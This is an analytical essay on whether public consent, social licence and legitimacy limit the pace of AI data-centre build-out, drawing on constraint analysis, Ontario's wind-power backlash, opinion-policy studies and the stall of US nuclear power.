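# Public consent as a limit on the pace of advanced AI

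## What would it mean for public consent to set the pace of AI?

Public consent to a technology is citizens' willingness to let it go ahead. They show it in votes, permits and purchases, or by not resisting. Artificial intelligence needs this consent more visibly than most software has, because companies train and run their most capable models in large data centres that use land, water and electricity other people also want. In 2026 some executives and commentators warned that the public might refuse. If enough people did, they could delay transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did.

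One such warning came from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), Nadella said that AI has to do something useful for people, communities and industries, or "we will quickly lose even the social permission" to spend scarce energy on generating tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes and produces. He wanted to see results in health, education, public services and the competitiveness of firms large and small.

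That March, Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes, two members of the Forum's staff writing in their own names, put the point more strongly. In *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence*, they argue that AI's next phase of growth will depend on public legitimacy as much as on energy, capital and compute (the computing power used to train and run models), and they call a social licence a prerequisite. In August, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column ranked public opposition to American data centres above energy, chips and China as the most pressing danger to AI. Its reporters had heard from Republicans and AI chief executives who could not find a message to change public opinion. Their accounts are good evidence of what they fear, but weaker evidence of how many data centres will go unbuilt.

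Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) gave an earlier, milder version of the claim that public consent sets the pace of AI. It predicted that distrust would slow the adoption of AI and increase demands for oversight, but it did not mention building sites. On the rival view, the pace depends instead on the supply of advanced chips, the supply of electricity, investors' money, or safety rules.

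### Popularity, consent, social licence and legitimacy

People on both sides of this argument confuse four ideas. The simplest is popularity, which is what people tell pollsters they like. Consent, as the term is used here, is about what people do. Someone who dislikes AI but uses it at work every day and has never been to a planning meeting is consenting. Someone who admires AI may still withhold consent by fighting a data centre near their home.

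A social licence is a community's informal and revocable acceptance of an industry, separate from its legal permits. Jim Cooney, a mining executive, is usually credited with coining the phrase in 1997, but Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found it in newspapers from 1996. In August of that year, the head of the National Australia Bank worried that Australian banks' social licence was weak. In December, the deputy chairman of the mining company BHP used the term to explain a failure on the Ok Tedi river in Papua New Guinea. BHP had dealt with most of the communities along the river, but had not paid enough attention to the group with the worst sedimentation. The dispute went to litigation and was later settled. When the Canadian forestry company MacMillan Bloedel took up the idea, its managers looked for a definition and found none,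 so they defined it themselves as meeting social expectations beyond the law.

One weakness of the metaphor is that no office issues a social licence, and nobody can look up whether a company holds one. The New Zealand institute Landcare Research, in *Methodological and analytical approaches to gauge social licence to operate*, adds that a community may revoke it at any stage of a project. A developer with every legal permit can therefore lose its social licence halfway through construction.

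Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that those who hold a power or build a technology have the right to do so, which goes deeper than accepting any single project. Most researchers on organisations start from the sociologist Mark Suchman's 1995 definition. As reported in *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), it describes legitimacy as a "generalized perception or assumption" that what an entity does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the standards of some socially constructed system of norms, values, beliefs and definitions. Legitimacy therefore depends on the audience, and two audiences with different norms can disagree about the same company. Suchman later joined others in advising researchers to drop the word "desirable", because it invites confusion with status and reputation. Dropping it also makes clear that legitimacy differs from popularity,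 as with the tax office, which hardly anyone loves but most people pay.

Deephouse and colleagues also separate two grades of legitimacy that matter for data centres. An organisation is "accepted" when nobody has thought to question it, and "proper" when somebody has examined it and approved. Being accepted is more secure, so an industry that has to defend itself at public hearings has already lost some of that security, even if it wins them all. The same chapter draws on an older distinction between performance challenges, in which critics complain that an organisation has failed to deliver what it promised, such as jobs or lower taxes, and value challenges, in which they object to its purpose, however well it performs. A developer can answer a performance challenge with money or better engineering, but it has much less to offer someone who thinks nobody should be building such machines.

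The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes two sources of legitimacy in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003). With input legitimacy, or "government by the people", citizens accept decisions because the process responds to what they want. With output legitimacy, or "government for the people", they accept decisions because these solve common problems. Scharpf holds that strength in one does not fully make up for weakness in the other. Nadella's warning is almost wholly about output. But a resident who learns of a data centre only after the council has agreed to it in private has a complaint about input, which better cancer drugs would not resolve.

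Scharpf was writing about governments, but Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that the public judges AI companies by similar standards because they set rules for what people can see, say and find out, without the public ever having authorised them to. Abiri's precedent is social media, which let far more people publish but still faced a crisis of legitimacy as users asked why a handful of firms should govern speech. People could question the legitimacy of AI companies in the same way, even if their AI is useful and well behaved.

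Scharpf's account also helps explain the timing. Legitimacy gives people a reason to go along with a decision that harms their interests, even when they could easily evade it, so the need for it grows with the importance of the interests at stake. For decades few people asked whether European institutions were legitimate, because they mostly dealt with matters few voters cared about. The question became pressing when they moved into employment, welfare and security. By the same logic, a chatbot on a website needs little legitimacy, but an industry that people associate with their electricity bills, the fields outside town and the loss of their jobs needs a great deal, and may need it quite suddenly.

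### From the building site to everyday use

Opposition to data centres can affect AI development because its stages depend on one another. Companies need data centres to train a model and to run it for users. They earn nothing from the model until they release it, and little after that unless people use it routinely. Investors fund the next round of data centres because of this revenue or because they expect it. The build-out is the construction of these data centres and their power supply.

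In Axios's account of the loop running downward, voters revolt, politicians of both parties follow them, fewer data centres are built, companies have less compute to improve their models and products, and investors begin to doubt the huge sums they have committed. Nadella's remarks at Davos describe a break at the other end of the loop, among customers. *Satya Nadella’s biggest AI bubble warning yet* (Angelo, 2026) reports him saying that one sign of a bubble would be if all the talk were about technology firms. The same article cites a PwC survey of chief executives in which 56% reported getting nothing out of AI so far. Customers who see no benefit can deprive the build-out of money without taking any political action.

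The public can therefore interrupt the loop in several places, with different effects. Refusing a permit reduces future capacity, while a law against releasing a certain kind of model leaves the data centres in place. A company short of compute can still choose how to use what it has. It might protect the training of its next model and make its customers wait, losing some revenue. Less building therefore reduces the total supply of compute, but not necessarily the share used for the most advanced research.

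### When a limit binds

Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes may well be right that public acceptance is a prerequisite for AI, but cooling equipment and electricians are prerequisites too. Saying that consent sets the pace is a stronger claim, because it means that consent is the binding constraint. A constraint binds when loosening it, with every other limit unchanged, would raise output. A textbook exercise from the technical publisher O'Reilly shows the difference in a factory that makes camshafts and gears. Under the best production plan, the factory uses all its labour and machine time and has 1,700 pounds of steel left over, which is called "slack". Labour and machine time are therefore binding constraints. Steel is not, because more of it would not raise output, even though the factory cannot make anything without it.

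Development economists turned this arithmetic into a method. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) is meant to help governments that face long lists of possible reforms but have the political strength for only a few. It treats each distortion in an economy as a constraint and gives it a multiplier, λ (lambda), which measures the direct gain in welfare from loosening that constraint slightly. A constraint that does not bind has a λ of zero. The paper advises governments to target the distortion with the largest λ, which may look quite small. For instance, a country might have very high taxes on foreign borrowing and gain almost nothing by abolishing them, because it lacks investments worth borrowing for. Public anger at data centres could similarly be very large and easy to see but, for now, have little effect on the pace of AI.

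An example with invented numbers makes this concrete. Suppose that four things limit how much data-centre capacity a country can add in a year, and that each new gigawatt (about the output of a large nuclear reactor) needs all four. Then

capacity built = min(chips, power, capital, permitted sites),

where each term is the number of gigawatts that the input would allow by itself.

| Case | Chips | Power | Capital | Permitted sites | Built | Binding limit |
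|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Starting point | 14 | 10 | 16 | 18 | 10 | Power |
| B. Opponents block a third of the sites | 14 | 10 | 16 | 12 | 10 | Power |
| C. Opponents block more | 14 | 10 | 16 | 8 | 8 | Sites |
| D. As in B, but with more power | 14 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 12 | Sites |

Between A and B, opponents stop six gigawatts of projects. Developers write off their planning costs, but the country builds exactly as much as before because it never had the electricity for those six gigawatts. In C, opponents have stopped ten gigawatts in all, and construction falls by two. Counting all the blocked projects as lost AI capacity would therefore overstate the loss fivefold. From C onward, each further site that opponents block reduces construction by a full gigawatt. In economists' terms, the multiplier on sites has gone from zero to one.

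People tend to overlook case D. Opposition is no stronger than in B, where it made no difference, but the power companies have caught up, so permits are now the limit. Consent can become the binding constraint even if public opinion doesn't change, because engineers and investors have dealt with the other limits. Local opposition could therefore have no effect on the pace one year and account for all of the delay three years later.

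This simplifies real inputs in two ways. First, companies can substitute, for instance by paying more for a worse site, so a tightening limit usually takes effect gradually. Second, and more serious for the argument, the four columns are not independent. Residents can refuse a transmission line or a gas plant as readily as a data centre, and their refusal is then counted under power. Lenders who expect trouble over permits will ask for a higher return, and the refusal is then counted under capital. "We ran out of power" and "people would not let us build" sometimes describe the same event, and much of the dispute over consent is about which description to use.

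### Four tests

Economists can't observe the multipliers directly, so they look for symptoms. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) turned the theory into working methods, and *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) set out the resulting four tests for workers' skills. The tests can also be applied to consent, with some care.

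If consent is scarce, it should command a high price. No market quotes that price, so an analyst has to estimate a shadow price, which is roughly what a developer would give for one more unit of consent. Signs of a high price would include a premium on land that already has its permits, promises to hold down the neighbours' electricity bills, and gifts to towns. Axios reports that in August 2026 Meta announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments in places where it owns or plans data centres. That is small compared with the roughly $600 billion that Goldman Sachs expected the United States to invest in AI that year, so consent may still be cheap. But Santos and Hani warn that observed prices are misleading wherever there is rationing, as when a country has low electricity tariffs and frequent blackouts. If a council would refuse a project at any price, it is rationing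 consent, and the sums that developers pay elsewhere understate how scarce consent is.

If public consent is the binding constraint, output should also change when that constraint tightens or loosens. For example, construction should pick up soon after a state lifts a moratorium, which is a temporary official halt to approvals or construction. If developers get their permits and then wait years for a grid connection, consent was not the binding constraint. The comparison has to cover a wide enough area to count projects that move to a neighboring county, since those moves don't reduce total construction. It also has to follow the same places over time. Opposition is likely to be strongest where companies build most, so comparing places at a single moment would make protest seem not to slow construction.

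Firms that run into a real limit try to get around it. If the limit is consent, they might build abroad or far from any town, or lobby for preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one. Some workarounds are better evidence than others that consent is the limit. A company that installs gas turbines on its own land is mainly avoiding the wait for a grid connection. One that moves to the desert may want cheap land and sunshine as much as an absence of neighbours. Lobbying to strip counties of their zoning power is stronger evidence, because it is hard to explain unless counties are blocking or slowing projects. OpenAI's courting of state and local officials, which Axios also describes, is closer to seeking consent than to avoiding it.

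The remaining test is called "camels and hippos". A desert has camels and hardly any hippos because camels need less water, so an observer could infer from the animals alone that water is scarce. Similarly, where skills are the binding constraint, Santos and Hani expect industries that use few skilled workers to do comparatively well. If consent were scarce, the camels would be AI companies that need few new permits, such as those that own big campuses approved years ago, get more work out of the chips they already have, or operate in countries where residents have little say. A newcomer that needs several enormous sites near towns would be a hippo. If the camels gain ground on the hippos, that is only weak evidence for the consent thesis, because an old campus normally has an old grid connection too and would be just as valuable in a power shortage.

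Mercer-Blackman writes in *Constraints to growth* that development banks which adopted the method seldom ended up with clear priorities, because almost any problem can pass for a major constraint in some context. The same could easily happen with consent. Anyone who looks for expensive concessions and companies seeking friendlier counties will find them, whether or not consent is what holds AI back. Santos and Hani stress that an input binds only if it is scarcer than the inputs it works with. Anyone who runs the four tests on consent therefore also has to run them on chips, power and capital, and compare Meta's billion with the premiums companies pay to get processors and turbines early.

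## How does public disapproval turn into delay?

Disapproval slows a technology only when it reaches someone who can withhold something the technology needs. There are five main routes. Officials refuse permits. Objectors prolong the process until the project costs far more than planned. Voters punish the politicians or regulators who allowed it. Investors and firms stay away because they expect trouble. Buyers or users reject the product. Opponents who find one route closed often try another, so a government that takes away a council's right to refuse may face the same opposition at the next election.

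### Political, community and market acceptance

Renewable energy researchers encountered this problem early, because developers struggled to build wind farms even though the public said it liked them. *Social Acceptance of Renewable Energy Innovation* (Wüstenhagen, Wolsink and Bürer, 2007) addressed this by dividing acceptance into three kinds. Socio-political acceptance is the general public's acceptance of a technology and the policies behind it. Community acceptance comes from people who live beside a particular project. Market acceptance comes from consumers and, according to the reference work *Wind Energy The Facts*, also from investors and firms. Swiss researchers were still using these three categories in December 2025.

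A technology can lose one kind of acceptance and keep the others. In Ontario, Canada, in 2010, 90% of people in a representative poll supported wind energy in their region, and companies were hurrying to sign contracts for turbines. Yet more than 50 local groups were fighting wind projects. Wind power had political and market acceptance but had lost acceptance in the communities next to the turbines. An AI company could have the reverse problem if a town welcomes its data centre and plenty of customers pay for its products, but a national majority wants the government to restrict it. A national poll about AI is therefore a poor guide to whether a county board will rezone a field for a data centre, or whether an accountant will renew an AI subscription.

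Permits depend mainly on community acceptance, elections on political acceptance, and investment and sales on market acceptance. Delay links these three kinds of acceptance. For example, neighbours who can only postpone a hearing may raise a project's costs until its lenders no longer want to fund it.

### Refused permits

A veto point is a stage at which a council, court, regulator or other body can stop a project. Suppose a data centre needs six separate approvals, so that a single refusal can stop it, and has a 90% chance of getting each. If the decisions are independent, its chance of getting all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. That is probably too low, because real decisions are not independent, and a well-designed project with good lawyers tends to do well at every stage. A developer can also appeal, redesign or move after a refusal, in which case the refusal delays the project instead of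 ending it. Countries differ greatly in how many opportunities they give opponents to block a project, and this difference was central to the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt's comparison of national disputes over nuclear power.

Ontario's government legislated against this risk. Its Green Energy Act of 2009 removed local authorities' power to approve or reject wind projects. Dalton McGuinty, then the premier, later explained why in an interview for *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (Stokes, 2015). He expected each mayor to see the financial benefit to the town but send the developer elsewhere to spare the neighbours. After seven such refusals, he thought, word would get out that Ontario was not serious. The law did what he wanted. Between 2006 and 2012 only one onshore project failed, because it lacked finance, and by 2011 the province had signed contracts for about 5,500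 megawatts of wind power. Seventy-eight municipalities passed resolutions against turbines, but the resolutions had no legal effect.

### What a delay costs

A long wait for permits may badly harm a project even if it eventually gets them. The developer has usually borrowed money for land, buildings and equipment, and while nothing is running, interest accumulates and the expected revenue doesn't come in. How much these losses matter depends on how fast the equipment ages.

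The table compares two invented projects. Each developer has spent $10 billion when objectors stop its project for two years, and each pays 8% a year for its capital. The power station earns a modest income for 40 years from the day it opens. The data centre earns four times as much a year, but its chips will be obsolete five years after purchase, even if they have not been used.

| Billions of dollars | Power station | Data centre |
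|---|---|---|
| Spent before opening | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Yearly income after running costs | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Value of all future income, opening on time | 11.9 (40 years) | 16.0 (5 years) |
| **Surplus, opening on time** | **1.9** | **6.0** |
| Debt at opening, after a two-year delay | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Value of all future income, opening late | 11.9 (40 years) | 10.3 (3 years) |
| **Surplus, opening late** | **0.3** | **−1.4** |

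Future income is discounted at the same 8%. In both cases, two years' interest comes to 10 × (1.08² − 1), or about $1.7 billion. This takes nearly all the power station's surplus, although the station still has its full 40 years of income ahead. The data centre incurs the same extra interest and also loses two of its five earning years, worth $8 billion in revenue, so the delay turns a very profitable project into a loss.

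A developer can reduce the cost of a delay by buying the chips last. If it has spent only $2 billion on land and buildings when the objections arrive, two years' interest is about $0.3 billion, and it can install newer chips when the site opens. It may also be able to send chips it already owns to another site. But its income of $4 billion a year still starts two years late, and competitors may permanently take some of its customers.

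The same quick payback makes big concessions affordable. If the data centre's developer gave the town $1 billion, a tenth of the total cost, it would lose three months' income and still have a surplus of $5 billion. The same gift would take more than half the power station's surplus. Meta may therefore have offered $1 billion to public services near its data centres because that was cheaper than waiting, rather than out of desperation. The calculation assumes that customers turn up and pay, and that residents would drop their opposition in return for money.

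### Punishment at the polls: Ontario's wind turbines

Ontario's opponents of wind power could not block turbines through the permit process, but they could still vote. Stokes used the 2011 provincial election to measure how many votes they turned against the governing Liberal Party. This is normally hard to measure because developers and governments tend to put unpopular facilities where they expect little resistance, so places with and without them differ from the start. Ontario offered a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control sort people into groups almost as an experimenter would. Communities could not refuse turbines, and the government paid a flat price for the electricity, so developers built where the wind was strongest and a landowner would agree.

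Stokes mapped every proposed or operating wind project above 10 megawatts and matched the turbines to 6,186 voting precincts in the 26 electoral districts with such projects. An average precinct has about 350 voters. By 2011, 184 precincts had a proposed or operating turbine, and 52 of those had an operating one. Stokes then compared how the Liberal vote changed between 2003 and 2011 in precincts with and without turbines. This method removes fixed differences between precincts, but it assumes that the Liberal vote would have changed by the same amount in both groups if there had been no turbines.

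The Liberals' share of the vote fell by about 4 to 5 percentage points more in precincts with a proposed turbine, and by about 8 to 10 points more where a turbine was running. Losses extended three kilometres from the turbines, then faded until they were undetectable. As a check, Stokes used wind strength to predict where developers would propose turbines, compared 354 precincts within three kilometres of a proposal with 354 similar ones farther away, and estimated a loss of about 8 points. Stokes found no significant effect when applying the same test to the 2003 election, before the turbines came.

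Voters also seem to have known which government was responsible. The federal Liberals, who had no say over the policy, lost only about a quarter as much support near turbines as the provincial party did. Most of the provincial loss came from people switching their vote, although turnout also rose by about two percentage points where developers had proposed turbines.

In total, the Liberals lost roughly 6,050 votes. They ended one seat short of a majority, and newspapers blamed the turbines, but Stokes concludes that the lost votes may not have changed the result in any single district. The estimate leaves out any city voters who chose the Liberals because of their climate policy, so the party's net loss could have been smaller. Even so, the government froze its wind policy in 2012. Stokes thinks the local backlash was the likely reason, which is plausible, but the natural experiment measures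 votes and cannot establish why ministers acted.

If Stokes is right about the freeze, the fear of losing office over a technology is enough to make politicians slow it down. American politicians had to weigh a similar risk over data centres in the 2026 elections. Regulators can face it directly too, since voters in some American states elect the commissioners who oversee electricity companies.

### Investors who leave early and buyers who never come

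Investors can act on the same fear before anyone protests. If lenders to the power station in the table become nervous about local opposition and want 10% a year instead of 8%, the value of its 40 years of income falls from $11.9 billion to $9.8 billion. That is less than it costs to build, so nobody builds it. It won't appear in any count of blocked projects, because no council refused it and no objector delayed it. At the same 10%, the data centre still has a surplus of more than $5 billion.

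Opposition may delay AI more through the electricity supply than through data centres. Power stations and transmission lines take a long time to earn back their cost, so a small increase in perceived risk can be enough to stop a project. An AI company that needs the electricity badly enough could pay for the plant or guarantee its income, but its own investors would then bear the risk.

Firms also withdraw because they expect opposition. A developer may drop plans for a county after seeing opposition in a neighboring one, or a company may leave a product unreleased because it expects a hostile regulator. Such decisions are difficult to attribute to public disapproval, because firms usually have several reasons and may prefer to give the least embarrassing one.

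Buyers and users can cancel a subscription or keep doing a job the old way. One person's refusal has little effect, but some buyers decide for many people at once, as when a hospital or school system rejects a product for everyone in it. Refusing a chatbot is much easier than refusing wind power was in Ontario, where developers sold their electricity under long-term contracts with the government and households that hated the turbines had no easy way to avoid paying for them.

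### Does policy follow public opinion?

Voters can slow a technology by punishing politicians at elections only if politicians respond to what ordinary people want. The best-known evidence that they do not is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Gilens and Page took 1,779 questions from American national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a proposed policy change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, who stood in for the economic elite. They also recorded which side the major interest groups took.

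Taken alone, the views of middle-income Americans predicted policy quite well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page added the affluent and interest groups to the same model, that figure fell to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. With the other two influences held neutral, the chance of a policy change stayed near 30% whether few or many average citizens wanted it. The chance rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent went from one in five to four in five.

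If this is right, mass disapproval of AI would achieve little unless wealthy people or organised groups shared it. But middle-income and affluent Americans agree so often that it is hard to separate their influence. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reanalysed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times, a gap that chance could easily produce. Another reanalysis, *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, found that even when the two groups differ in how strongly they support a policy, they tend to rank policies in the same order.

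Gilens and Page anticipated part of this reply, arguing that citizens who get what they want only because richer people want it too have "democracy by coincidence" and no influence of their own. They restated their central finding in a response to critics on Election Law Blog. Counting wins can also give different results depending on how disagreement is defined. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) reports that Bowman (2020) tried many definitions and found highly inconsistent win rates, though the preferences of the wealthy still affected policy and those of other groups did not have the same effect. Persson and Sundell's own data cover about 3,000 proposals in 30 European countries. On average, policy outcomes matched the preferences of 57.1% of high-income citizens and 53.7% of low-income ones, a small gap that recurs across most countries and years. It seems fair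 to conclude that the affluent have more influence than other people, and that nobody has shown average citizens to have none.

American government makes it much easier to stop a change than to bring one about. Gilens and Page found that even when at least 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time, whereas majorities that opposed a change were likely to get their way. Branham and colleagues' data show the same pattern. When affluent Americans wanted a change that middle-income Americans opposed, it failed in 67 of 107 cases.

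This helps the opponents of AI when a developer needs a new decision, such as a rezoning, a tax exemption or approval for a transmission line, because residents only have to prevent it. It works against residents who want a moratorium on data centres that the zoning code already allows, because they are then the ones asking for change. Both studies also used national surveys about mostly national policies, and a county commissioner who knows many of the people at a hearing may respond to them quite differently from a senator.

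### The public as a thermostat

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed a more hopeful account of democracy in 1995. In his thermostatic model, the public asks for less of a policy as it gets more of it, much as someone turns the heating down once the room is warm. Wlezien and Soroka (2012), in *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*, write the idea as

R = P* − P,

where P* is the amount of a policy that the public wants, P is the amount it has, and R is its demand for more. When R is negative, people want less. A second equation closes the loop, making the next change in policy depend partly on R and partly on which party governs. The model has held up well for major areas of public spending in the United States, Britain and Canada.

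Suppose the public wants an AI build-out of 50 on some scale. If the build-out is at 30, people welcome more. If it reaches 70, they want to cut it back, even though nobody has changed their mind about how much is right. Opposition to data centres could therefore grow just because there are more of them. It would also limit itself, since each successful restriction would bring the build-out closer to the level people want and so reduce their anger. However, Wlezien's evidence concerns government spending, and the same pattern may not hold for private construction that the government only permits.

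The thermostat also requires the public to notice what is happening. In *Beyond the Thermostat*, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018) doubt that most people follow policy in detail. They suggest that people instead infer it from which party holds the White House. In their worked example, the Democrats stand at 30 and the Republicans at 70 on a 100-point scale, with a third of voters to the left of both parties, a third between them and a third to the right. When a Republican president replaces a Democrat, the middle third switches from wanting less government to wanting more. The share wanting more doubles from 33% to 67%, although nobody's underlying preference has changed.

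### When opinion counts

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because public opinion has more influence under some conditions than others. One condition is salience, or how much people care about an issue and pay attention to it. Wlezien and Soroka find that opinion and policy move together on salient issues but not on obscure ones, where the public hardly reacts and politicians gain little by listening. Gilens and Page cite an older argument by the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider that obscurity tends to favour business. A little-noticed zoning amendment is therefore safer for a developer than a widely reported one. Federalism can also blur responsibility, since voters may not know whether to blame the county, the state or Washington for a data centre. Ontario's voters were good at identifying who was responsible for wind turbines, perhaps because turbines are hard to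 overlook and campaigners' signs named the responsible party.

Harms concentrated in one place are just as important. Most people in Ontario gained a little from wind power and had little reason to vote on it, while a small minority lived near a built or proposed turbine, and many of them cared a great deal. Because people vote where they live, the government could easily see the opponents' votes, while the supporters' votes were scattered among dozens of other issues. The government could therefore find it worthwhile to freeze a policy that 90% of people liked. The opposite happens when harms are spread thinly over a whole country. Far more people fear that AI will depress wages everywhere than live near any data centre, but each of them can leave the campaigning to somebody else.

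Stokes cites research that the opponents who mobilise tend to be older, richer, better educated and more likely to vote. If so, local protest may succeed partly because it comes from the kind of people Gilens and Page think governments listen to. Stokes also warns that projects may move to poorer places instead.

Discontented voters can use an election to oppose a technology only if a party shares their position. Both of the Ontario Liberals' main rivals promised to scrap the wind subsidy, so angry residents could vote for either of them. When every party supports a technology, its opponents must rely on councils, courts and their own purchases instead. Supporters have no party to vote for if every party turns against the technology, and restrictions can then pass whoever wins.

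Agreement between the parties also affects how long discontent lasts. Coggins and colleagues find that the thermostat works only on issues where the parties regularly take opposite sides, such as the size of the welfare state. On other issues, opinion may hardly move for years. But when a social movement or a series of powerful events does change it, the change tends to last because it never depended on who was in power. If hostility to AI crosses party lines, a new president would probably not be enough to reverse it.

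## Did public opposition stop nuclear power?

Nuclear power is the main historical test of whether a public can stop a technology it has turned against. American electricity companies ordered 42 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none for the rest of the century. Opponents campaigned throughout the 1970s, but over the same years plants became more expensive, growth in electricity demand slowed and public trust fell. The timing alone therefore can't show which of these three changes was responsible for the drop in orders.

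The popular explanation for why nuclear power stalled in the United States is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) defend a version of this explanation, arguing that the accident turned the public against nuclear energy, halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and led to decades of stagnation.

### Orders collapsed before the accident

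The yearly figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, grouped here into five periods, show a different order of events.

| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1970 | 117 | 0 | 80 |
| 1971–1974 | 129 | 16 | 49 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 46 |
| 1979–1984 | 0 | 60 | 2 |
| 1985–2003 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

In the four years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, utilities cancelled almost three reactors for every one they ordered. Of the 124 cancellations, 53 (43%) came before 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013) put the share at 40%. They also point out, in an essay on Koomey's website, that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. The last order that produced a working reactor was therefore at least five years old when the accident happened.

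Regulators issued 46 permits between 1975 and 1978, only slightly fewer than in the previous four years, although utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors. If official refusals had been what limited construction, many orders should have been waiting for permits. However, most of these permits were for reactors ordered earlier, and some utilities may have stopped ordering because they expected trouble later.

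A better argument for the accident's importance is that without Three Mile Island, reactor orders might have recovered from the slump of the late 1970s. They had recovered once before, falling from 29 in 1967 to 9 in 1969 and then climbing to a record within four years. Nobody can rule out a second recovery, but utilities would have needed a reason to start ordering again, and in the early 1980s they had more power stations than they could use.

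The fleet kept growing for years after the accident because utilities finished many of the plants they had started. The number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 11% to 19%. But Power Magazine's *The Big Picture* reports that by 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 units, after spending about $10 billion on the ones they cancelled.

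### Demand, interest rates and lawsuits

Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, but growth fell to around 3% after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979. Because a plant took ten years to build, utilities had to plan for demand a decade ahead. A utility that planned for 7% growth would expect to need a system 97% larger after ten years. If demand grew by only 3% a year, it would need one 34% larger, and almost two-thirds of the planned expansion would be surplus even without public opposition.

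Utilities like to have 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak demand. In Koomey and Hultman's data, this margin reached 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, then stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984. Some utilities deliberately slowed work on reactors already under construction because they didn't need the power.

High interest rates hurt nuclear plants more than most power plants, because so much of the cost comes before they sell any electricity. But rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, too late to explain the 1975 collapse in orders. They better explain the 42 cancellations of 1980–1982, which people often attribute to the Three Mile Island accident alone. A 1978 federal law opened electricity generation to competitors. Peter Bradford, a former nuclear regulator, argues that the resulting competitive markets ended nuclear construction, because investors had to bear the risk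 of cost overruns that utilities had previously passed on to their customers. The law also came after the collapse in orders, so it better explains why orders never recovered.

Opponents went to court early. In 1971, a ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland forced the federal regulator to carry out full environmental reviews, and licensing slowed while it rewrote its procedures. Construction permits fell from 10 in 1970 to 4 in 1971, then recovered to 14 by 1973 and 23 by 1974. Orders for new reactors rose every year from 1971 to 1973, so the ruling does not seem to have deterred utilities. Later cases did not stop plants outright either. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), Herbert Kitschelt found no case in the United States or West Germany in which an appeals court had permanently revoked a reactor's licence.

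Koomey and Hultman conclude that these other pressures together did more than the accident to prevent new orders. Their list of causes includes the industry's loss of credibility with the public, which began before 1979 with events such as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. But for most of the late 1970s, American utilities were like a country with more permitted sites than it can use. Opponents could block a reactor without reducing the electricity supply, because nobody needed the reactor. The same campaigns would have reduced capacity far more if demand had kept growing at 7%.

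### How much of the cost was due to regulation?

Opponents could also have hurt the industry without winning in court, by pressing for rules that made plants slower and more expensive to build. Several studies differ on how much of the rise in costs was due to regulation.

Koomey and Hultman (2007), in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970–2005*, calculated the cost of electricity as it left each of 99 American reactors. They did this mainly to check the forecasts for a new generation of plants, and found some of them suspiciously far below the historical medians. Costs rose both before and after Three Mile Island, so something other than the accident was making plants more expensive. The study does not estimate how much of the increase came from regulation, opposition or bad management.

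Supporters of nuclear power objected that researchers had drawn general lessons from too few countries. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. They used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if each plant were built in one night. On this measure the United States was an outlier, since costs rose much less in many other countries and fell in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs the reactors. The paper concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

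If so, American institutions deserve much of the blame, and Nordhaus points to the accident in particular. He writes in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that about a third of the American fleet was then under construction, that the cost of these plants soared, and that the United States stopped building as a result. Pielke writes in *Can America Build Nuclear Again* that plants caught in mid-construction cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long. He attributes this mainly to rules that changed during construction. This is plausible, because many utilities had started building with as little as 10% of the design finished, so a new requirement could mean tearing out work they had already paid for.

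The Three Mile Island accident cannot explain the earlier rise in costs, though. The Cato Institute reports that costs had already risen by 190% among the 48 reactors that utilities began from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. One later plant, Florida's St. Lucie-2, took only six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while some other plants under the same federal regulator were costing more than three times as much.

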